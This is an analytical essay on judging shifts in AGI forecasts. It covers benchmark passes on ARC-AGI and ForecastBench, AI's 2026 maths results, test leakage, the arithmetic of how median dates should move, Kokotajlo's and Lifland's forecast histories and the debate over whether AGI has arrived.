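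AI took five years to pass ARC-AGI-1, less than two to pass ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to pass ARC-AGI-3. Even if each pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of short timelines, three independent passes have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would raise a reader's probability of short timelines from 25% to 53%. The actual combined ratio is lower because the same advances helped with more than one version. Even so, it can be a mistake to dismiss all three passes when there is a good reason to dismiss each one.

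*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". That suits benchmark builders, because researchers have no use for a saturated test. But a moving target is a poor basis for a forecast, since there will nearly always be a newest test that AI is failing. Chollet's rule from 2024 at least provides an end point. According to Faisal, however, the foundation's ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas, which most people can't do on demand either. If ordinary people find that test hard, an AI's failure on it would not count against AGI under Chollet's rule.

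Whether o3 reached human level also depends on which people it is compared with. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85% on the original puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, and notes that the first two people to try the private ones scored 97% and 98%. o3 was well above human level if the standard is the online workers' average, just above it by Chollet's figure, and still below it if the standard is those two people.

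### ForecastBench

A dispute about whether AI can forecast as well as superforecasters centres on which human baseline to use. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for probabilities on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. The questions are about future events, so the answers cannot be in the systems' training data. Half come from data series such as share prices and inflation, and half from prediction websites. The institute uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

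In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, so they projected that it would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. They also called accurate AI forecasts a sign of "genuine capability", because a model can't have memorised events that haven't happened yet.

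By mid-2026 the institute was announcing that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline was a snapshot from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. The company added that many of the questions were about data series rather than the unfamiliar political events its clients ask about.

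Freezing the baseline is a good way to stop people from moving the standard, but the questions changed. Bastani and colleagues had said that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared no questions, so the comparison relied on other models that shared questions with each, and therefore on estimates of how hard each set of questions was. "Indistinguishable" means only that the institute could not detect a difference, and differences are harder to detect when the estimates are uncertain.

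The institute had also disclosed that some models copied the current market forecast when they were given it on questions from prediction websites. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the forecasts it was given. The institute keeps a separate leaderboard for models without that information, where AI was improving faster, by 0.036 a year. Good Judgment complained that the 2026 announcement did not mention copying, so readers could not tell whether the top systems were making independent judgments.

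Good Judgment does well on the first question because it raised its main objections before the result. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quoted several superforecasters who said such a result would mean little, because the baseline was old and many questions suited machines.

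The same post is less convincing on the second question. It also cited the superforecasters' lead on the leaderboard, including a lead of almost 50% on market questions. Citing that lead is fair where the flaws favour AI, since a human lead despite them is more impressive. But errors in adjusting for question difficulty could favour either side, so if they make a tie unreliable, they make a human lead unreliable too.

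On the third question, others can test the objection. If the baseline is the problem, people should still beat AI when both answer the same questions at the same time and people can update their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a contest of roughly this kind, a 2026 Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions in which people took the first two places and an AI came third. Its author judged the best humans and the best AI systems too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which AI matched the market while superforecasters have consistently beaten it, but this comparison covers only one narrow subject.

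Good Judgment was right that the institute had not shown AI matching superforecasters at their best. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good individuals on short-term questions. Good Judgment had not made a prediction that failed, though it does have a commercial reason to prefer that superforecasters stay ahead. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has said that another frozen baseline would only "reset the clock", so the two should agree on the format before anyone sees the scores.

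### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI solved famous open problems faster than mathematicians ever had. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a full year was four. The results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

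One response is that AI succeeds only where a machine can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The reasoning is that a lab can have a model attempt thousands of problems, use a program to pick out the correct solutions, and train the model on those. No program can tell whether a business plan is wise, so a lab can't train a model on business plans in the same way.

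This argument predates most of the results. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI could automate a field if the model knows enough about the subject and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions. Anyone who held that view should have given AI a good chance of eventually proving important theorems, so the proofs are only weak evidence against it. The view does not include a timeline, though. A sceptic who accepted the two conditions and still expected the Riemann hypothesis to stand for decades made a large error about speed.

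Kapoor and Narayanan may not have changed their criteria either. In an earlier article, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A mathematical proof doesn't test either prediction. To show that they changed their criteria, a critic would need to find an earlier statement of theirs that solving famous problems would show broader ability.

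Sceptics could use this argument to explain away any benchmark that AI passes, because every benchmark has a scoring rule and so is in some sense checkable. If they decide which tasks are checkable only after AI succeeds at them, the argument can never be proved wrong. They could avoid this by sorting tasks in advance into two groups, those with answers that a program can mark in seconds and those that need a panel of experts to judge the work. The argument implies that AI will keep improving faster on the first group, so it is wrong if the gap between the groups closes over the next year or two.

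A second response to the proofs is that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a fast computer might find one by searching many cases without deep understanding, whereas proving that a conjecture holds in infinitely many cases usually takes an idea. If most of AI's successes were counterexamples, they might reflect computing power more than insight.

Djbinder tested the claim that AI had produced "only counterexamples" on the 300 most-mentioned problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the results from AI, slightly less than the quarter among results from people over the past decade. The claim is therefore false as a description of what AI achieved in 2026, though the comparison covers only well-known problems and doesn't measure how original the proofs were. Someone who offered the claim as a guess and dropped it after seeing the count has done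 nothing wrong.

A more careful version of the doubt is that people still choose the problems. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team credited AI with the ability to work exhaustively through open problems "once they are formalised", meaning once someone has stated them precisely. The foundation had already written in April that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were out of reach, so it can fairly say that it has kept to the same standard. To make that standard useful, it would need to say what a machine would have to invent and who would judge whether it was new.

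### When a test deserves less credit

There are three good reasons to discount a high score: the questions leaked into training, the developers built the system for the test, or the score does not predict useful work. Each reason needs its own evidence and should reduce the score's weight only as much as that evidence supports.

The best way to check for leakage, where a model has already seen the test questions, is to give the same model new questions that are equally hard. If it scores 95% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, about 25 points of its score came from having seen the test. If it scores 94% on the new ones, leakage explains almost none of its score. Patel described such an experiment, which the company Scale AI ran on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models, including Mistral's, did much worse on the new questions, but Claude and GPT models did about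 as well as before. Leakage was therefore a good reason to discount only some companies' scores.

Finding traces of a test in a model is weaker evidence. When the ARC Prize Foundation ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its puzzles, it supplied the grids as numbers without saying which colours they stood for. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code ARC-AGI uses. This shows that its training data included ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because anyone can download the public puzzles. It does not show that the data included the private test puzzles, or how much the exposure raised the model's score.

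**Optimisation for the test.** A developer can also prepare a system for a type of question without seeing the actual questions, for instance by generating millions of similar puzzles and training on them. In 2019 Chollet hoped nobody would be able to generate ARC puzzles this way. By 2024, he told Patel, a competitor had reached 35% with a very small language model pre-trained on millions of generated puzzles. According to Faisal, an even smaller model, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026. A model that small is no step towards doing office work, so a middling score on either test does not require general ability.

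Researchers can check whether a high score came from preparation for the test by giving the system a related task that its developers did not prepare for. The foundation hired people to build helper software for three of its games, then tried the software on others. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% without the software to 97.1% with it in one game, but scored 0% both times in another, so the 97.1% mostly reflected the work of the people who wrote the software. When a general-purpose model does well on games its makers never saw, as GPT-6 Astra did, the result is much harder to dismiss as a product of preparation.

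One reason to downgrade a test is that it fails to predict useful work. *On the Measure of Intelligence* included the demanding standard that designers of an intelligence test should measure how well success on it predicts success on a range of real-world tasks. They would rank many systems by test score and again by performance on practical jobs, then check whether the rankings agree. If systems with higher scores were no better at the jobs, everyone could stop arguing about what the test "really" measures.

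The foundation claims that ARC-AGI had predictive power, because scores on the first two versions rose sharply shortly before AI coding tools became widely useful. But many other measures of AI were rising at the time, and a single episode does not establish the statistical relationship that Chollet asked for in 2019. The benchmark may well have predictive power, but its defenders have not yet shown it, which limits what either camp can conclude from a low or high score.

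### Reading too much into a rising score

Forecasters with short timelines can make the opposite mistake by treating a benchmark as a measure of the distance to AGI for as long as its score is rising. In the 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet why ARC should be any different from MMLU and MATH, two older benchmarks whose scores had risen slowly and then quickly approached the maximum. ARC followed the same pattern, so Patel's hunch was better than Chollet's. But Patel also recalled that both older benchmarks had been meant as tests of AGI. Models had saturated them without becoming AGI, so their history made a high score on ARC likely but also gave a reason not to expect too much from it.

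Extrapolation carries a similar risk. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best AI forecasters stood at about 31 on Metaculus' scale in July 2026, against 36 for the best professionals, and that AI gains 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would match the best professionals in about six months and be well above any human by the middle of 2027. The first projection extends the data only a little. The second assumes that the trend continues past the human level, which Kapoor and Narayanan dispute because they think chance limits how well anyone can forecast. The post proposes a way to settle the disagreement. If AI reaches the level of top forecasters and stays there, the sceptics may have been right.

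The post relies too heavily on success stories. One founder said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. That may be true, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference, so a reader needs to know how many tried.

Enthusiasts sometimes explain away low scores, too. In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software made the model forget its earlier reasoning, and that the score tripled with software that let it remember. The company had an obvious interest in this explanation and offered it only after the bad result. But the explanation was specific enough to test, and it held up when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of software. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

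By December 2026 a newer version of Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Enthusiasts who think the adapter score is the one that matters could say so now, before the foundation releases ARC-AGI-4, and accept whatever score that setup produces.

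## Moving the date when progress falls short

A forecaster can also keep the same test and move the date. Each year that passes without AGI is evidence about when it will come, and a forecaster who ignores that evidence is usually making a mistake. Critics nevertheless tend to treat every later date as a retreat.

### How far a date should slip on its own

Write F(t) for the probability that a forecast gave to AGI arriving by time t. If that time comes without AGI, the forecaster has to discard that share of the probability, which leaves 1 − F(t). The new median splits the remainder in half, so it sits where the old forecast reached F(t) + (1 − F(t))/2. More simply:

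new median = the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + F(t)) / 2

If 30% of a forecast's probability was on dates that have passed without AGI, the new median is the old 65th percentile, because (1 + 0.30)/2 is 0.65. The invented forecaster from the first section gave AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030, and spread the rest thinly over the century. If the rest is spread evenly until 2100, each year after 2030 holds about 0.7%, and the 65th percentile is the end of 2051. That person could give a median of 2030 today and 2051 at the start of 2029 without having changed their mind about anything. Few real forecasts have such a flat tail, but the median of any forecast with a concentration of probability in the near term will move later quickly once that period has passed without AGI.

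The predicted date moves back more steadily when a forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI. If that chance is 10%, however long people have already waited, the median is always about 6.6 years away. The forecaster says mid-2033 at the start of 2027 and, if AGI still hasn't arrived, mid-2043 ten years later. The forecaster's belief about the yearly chance hasn't changed, even though the new date sounds like an excuse.

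A forecaster can even be justified in moving the date back by more than a year for each year that passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is either 20% or 5%, and considers the two equally likely. The median is six years away. After five years without AGI, the 20% figure is only about 30% likely to be right, down from 50%, and the median is eight and a half years away, up from six.

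If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, a forecast date would move back by about one year for each year that passed without it. A later date needs defending only to the extent that it moved further than that. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010 in a 1988 forecast and by 2040 in a 1999 one, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). His date moved back 30 years in 11 years, so about 19 years of the change need another explanation.

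### Two forecasters' dates since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left an unusually full record of their forecasts. In January 2026 the project collected their past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older entries are reconstructions or refer to slightly different targets. The April 2026 figures below apply the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported for both men. Kokotajlo's last entry comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

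| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | None (inferred from a 30% chance by 2040) |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | None (inferred from a 40% chance by 2040) |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None (for a "point of no return") |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, though he joined OpenAI that year |
| January 2025 | 2027 | No change |
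| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | Events were running slower than the AI 2027 scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
| November 2026 | before 2029 | METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic |

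The largest changes in forecast dates are the oldest and the least explained. Kokotajlo's date moved earlier by about 40 years between 2018 and late 2020, while the delay that made headlines in January 2026 was about two and a half years.

Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Whether it should have moved depends on how much probability he had put on 2023 and 2024. If it was only 6%, ruling out those years moves the median to the old 53rd percentile. That is probably a shift of months, which wouldn't show in a forecast rounded to the year. If he thought the yearly chance was constant, keeping the date meant raising that chance from about 14% to about 24%, which would need a reason. The release of GPT-4 might have been one, but it isn't in the record.

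Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped by about three and a half years, clearly more than the passage of time alone required. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave ranges for an easier milestone, an AI that could replace a lab's programmers, and each gave it only about a 10% chance of arriving before 2026. If Kokotajlo had given AGI even a 20% chance of arriving by then, the formula would have moved his median to the old 60th percentile, perhaps ten months later, leaving more than two and a half years of the slip to explain.

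Forecasts moved later partly because a hoped-for jump in progress never came. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. This was faster than before but still disappointed people who had expected more. Moving a date later for this reason is sound if the forecaster really had expected the jump, and Greenblatt had said so in an earlier post.

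Lifland started with much longer timelines.

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | People drawn to AI tend to favour early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably GPT-4 and another forecaster's update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten, but partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
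| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and high scores on AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 and 2028 for automated coding |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
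| November 2026 | at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027 | METR's report |

### The critique of the AI 2027 model

From late 2024, Lifland relied on a model for his dates, and in June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a lab's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. In March 2025 the best AI could complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete tasks that take a person about ten years. He also gave a 45% chance that the trend was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one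 before.

titotal pointed out that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The starting point therefore hardly matters. Counting 2,000 working hours to the year, the curve goes from 15 minutes to ten years in about 37 months. If AI could only manage tasks of 15 *nanoseconds* in 2025, the same curve would get there in about 45 months, just eight months later. A reader had tried this in the published code, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

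The 10% figure was also a guess with no uncertainty attached, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. titotal found places where the write-up misdescribed the code, and argued that the whole exercise looked more rigorous than it was. One argument for a speed-up was that labs were now releasing models sooner after training them, but this was evidence that progress had been slower than it looked. If older models had waited longer for release, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest.

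Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, dropped that argument. He admitted that a graph the team had promoted did not show a typical run of the model and that the model's two methods did not fit together well, and he paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. But he rejected the larger conclusion, arguing that a model limited to well-measured quantities would have to leave out things that obviously matter, and that this one was still the best available. He also defended the shape of the curve on the grounds that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite limit on task length, so the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential.

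That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right amount. With the model's other settings at their median values, including the bend moved its date 20 months earlier, from September 2028 to January 2027.

Lifland at first replied that the critique would not move the team's overall median much. He later added that it might, and in July he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033. In May, feedback had already moved the model's two medians for a superhuman coder from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. He named the mistakes and revised his forecasts in the direction they implied, which is more than most experts in Tetlock's studies did.

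### What the next model changed

The team replaced the model in December 2025, and the date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of the delay to new estimates of the inputs, another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and another to counting the computing power needed for experiments. The remaining two years were added because, in the new model, AI speeds up its own development less before coding is fully automated.

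The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the authors said they had not noticed that their model omitted this. They had also made a programming error that exaggerated the help from early AI systems. According to a note they added to *Timelines Forecast*, the error moved the date by about nine months.

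Only about 0.6 of the five years came from AI improving more slowly than the model predicted. Most of the rest came from the forecasters correcting their own arithmetic and assumptions, though headlines about a delay gave the impression that disappointing AI progress was the main reason.

Admitting an error is a good sign, but it does not guarantee a better date. Lifland wrote that he was glad he had distrusted the old model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and had given 2030 instead, because 2030 now looked more accurate. He was comparing his old forecast with his next model, since nothing had yet happened that could test the forecast. Kokotajlo wrote that he still felt automated coding could not be more than five years away, but that his intuitions were probably wrong. He mostly followed the model, but eleven months later the evidence favoured his intuition.

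### The newspapers' comparison

The newspapers that compared an old mode with a new figure in January 2026 also mixed up Kokotajlo and Lifland. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The project's website showed those new dates by default, but they came from running the model with Lifland's median settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a like-for-like change of about two and a half years.

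The authors could fairly say that they did not invent the distinction between mode and median afterwards. On the day of publication, Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Since November 2025, the website of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had carried a note that the team's medians were later than 2027. The Irish Examiner itself mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

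However, the authors had contributed to the confusion, and they acknowledged that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The median had moved later by the time they finished, and redating the story would have been a lot of work. The title therefore kept 2027, although that year was now a mode rather than a median.

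The gap between the median and the mode can be much larger for people with long timelines. The forum post *Updating my AI timelines* puts the median for "transformative AI" at about 2047 and the mode at around 2035. A reporter who quoted one figure this year and the other next year could wrongly report that the forecast had shifted by about 12 years.

### Earlier dates and new inputs in 2026

Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 what would change his mind. He expected benchmark trends to slow, and would shorten his timelines if they didn't. He would also shorten them if AI companies' revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and lengthen them if it only doubled. He wanted a good series of measurements of "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and said he might rebuild the model around it. He did not say how much each result would change his timelines, but few forecasters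 on either side have published even this much.

The trends did not slow down, and the forecast dates moved earlier. The table shows the two men's median forecasts for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
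| Early 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the reasons given in April were measurements, such as a faster doubling time for task length, but one was more of an impression. Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Tripling a length takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his new estimate of four months per doubling, the lower requirement accounted for about six of the roughly 18 months by which he brought the date forward. He may have been right to lower it, but he did so after seeing the jump in performance.

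His December forecast also broke the rule that nobody should expect to change their mind in a particular direction. He wrote that he had private information favouring shorter timelines, and that he planned to update in one to three months and expected his date to move earlier. He should have moved it at least part of the way at once.

In August 2026 the team stopped relying on task length alone and added coding uplift and revenue as inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend, which was much the same problem titotal had raised. The team came to favour uplift because it is easier to say how large the speed-up would be once people are no longer needed.

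A simple version of the new method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. (The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it lets AI speed up AI research.)

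The weakness of this method is that uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4 in a survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 to about September 2027.

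Replacing a model's main input is an easy way to get a preferred answer, so it matters that the team ran all three methods side by side. The methods gave similar dates, and the forecast changed little. The team conceded that they might have picked their inputs partly with the answer in mind, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple version before choosing some of his. The forecasts from August onward also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

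The next update came less than three months later and was much larger. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The team said the model had been wrong but could not establish why. The correction that had added the most time in December 2025 was giving AI a smaller role in its own development, and METR's report contradicts that part of the model most directly. The team was right to fix the old mistakes, but those mistakes may have been offsetting others in the opposite direction.

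In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a lab's whole research staff, would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. One of their methods was to keep only the simulated futures that matched METR's new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That figure deserves caution because, if fewer than one simulation in 25 matches, those that remain have the most extreme settings, and the model may be wrong in a way that none of them reflects. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. METR's estimate was also uncertain, and a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one would not have been surprising.

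Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, since the labs had been describing their own acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report concerned only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every other field, because that may require data that labs can't collect by doing more AI research. On that question, the report's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

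Forecasters can use the formula to work out in advance how far their median date should move if the AI they predict hasn't arrived by a given year. Patel reports that Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. If 2029 begins without such a system, and nothing else has changed their minds, Kokotajlo's median should move to at least the 75th percentile of his current forecast, and Erdil's to about the 60th percentile of his. Either forecaster could publish the resulting date now.

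### When long timelines get shorter

The passing of time alone can make a forecaster's median date later, but never earlier. A forecaster whose date moves earlier must have learned something or changed what they are forecasting, so people with long timelines who moved their dates earlier by decades have at least as much to explain as Kokotajlo did in 2025.

Lifland sometimes gave a reason for moving his date. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his date from 2060 to 2050. By mid-2024 he had moved it another 15 years, to 2035, but he says he has forgotten exactly why. His candour is unusual, and it shows that even forecasters who try to be honest may be able to reconstruct little of why they changed a date.

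The large surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, reveal even less about why forecasts changed. The median forecast for AGI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but a median doesn't show how any individual's forecast changed, and the two surveys had different respondents. The 2023 answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of AGI by a given year or the year by which AGI would reach a given probability. Some researchers probably reacted to ChatGPT, but the medians alone can't show how many did, or whether they thought their earlier forecasts had been mistaken.

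Explicit models make it easier to see which assumption failed and how correcting it changes the date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and got a median of 2050 for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040 for AGI. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's verdict that both were close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Cotra's 30% figure came mainly from a single paper about one image-recognition task. With up-to-date inputs, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

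Forecasters also influence one another's timelines. Lifland's shortened partly because of the people he spent time with, and Kokotajlo's lengthened after he talked to Greenblatt. In August 2026, Kokotajlo set the doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Listening to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but when forecasters who talk to each other change their timelines together, readers should not count each change as separate evidence.

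## Changing the definition of the target

A forecaster can also keep the date and change what is supposed to happen by then. "AGI by 2027" is a much safer prediction if AGI means a system that can hold a conversation and pass most exams than if it means one that could replace the staff of a bank.

If a harder definition of the target includes everything in an easier one, it can't be met before the easier one, so a forecaster who switches to it should expect the same date or a later one. If the forecaster moves the date earlier instead, the new definition can't be the reason.

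### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...", and argued that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour and that current models behave like experts in many subjects. They described sceptics who retreat after each AI success as dogmatic.

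Their standard became easier to meet as they answered objections. They answered the objection that AI systems don't set their own goals by saying that "intelligence does not require autonomy", since an oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent. They answered the objection that AI has no body by saying that demanding one reflects a bias towards humans. Daniel Story pointed out in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that their own definition takes humans as the measure. An alien that could only talk by radio might be very intelligent and still be unable to do many things humans do.

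They also compared AI with individual people, whom we call intelligent on much weaker evidence. That comparison is fair when the question is intelligence, but no individual can do almost everything humans can. An AI could have a broader range of abilities than any one person and still be unable to do most people's jobs, and many AGI forecasts are about when AI will be able to do those jobs.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus replied the same month in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, writing that claims that AGI had arrived "hinge on redefining what AGI has historically meant". In a post that New Savanna (2026) quotes, Capraro said the original standard was robustness, generalisation and reliability, and the new one was matching human behaviour on benchmarks.

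The reply appeals to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up how well the agent would do in every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones. The definition supports the demand for generality, but it measures only performance and sets no score that would count as AGI.

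Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour alone cannot show that a system has judgment or can correct its errors. Requiring evidence about the process makes their definition harder to meet than Legg and Hutter's, and no result could satisfy it unless someone specifies what evidence would be enough. Their best example is easier to test. When people rated news sources on thin or conflicting evidence, they often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while language models gave confident answers. A model would pass this test if it learned to hold back in the same cases.

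They discounted AI's proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity. That argument is weaker now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was already famous.

Nothing here shows that either side changed its own definition, but other people could use these definitions to defend failed predictions. For example, someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would do all office work by 2026 could cite the *Nature* article and claim to have been right.

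### A laboratory leader's definition

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 recommendations to the US government, which repeat his forecast that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The recommendations describe systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines—including biology, computer science, mathematics, and engineering".

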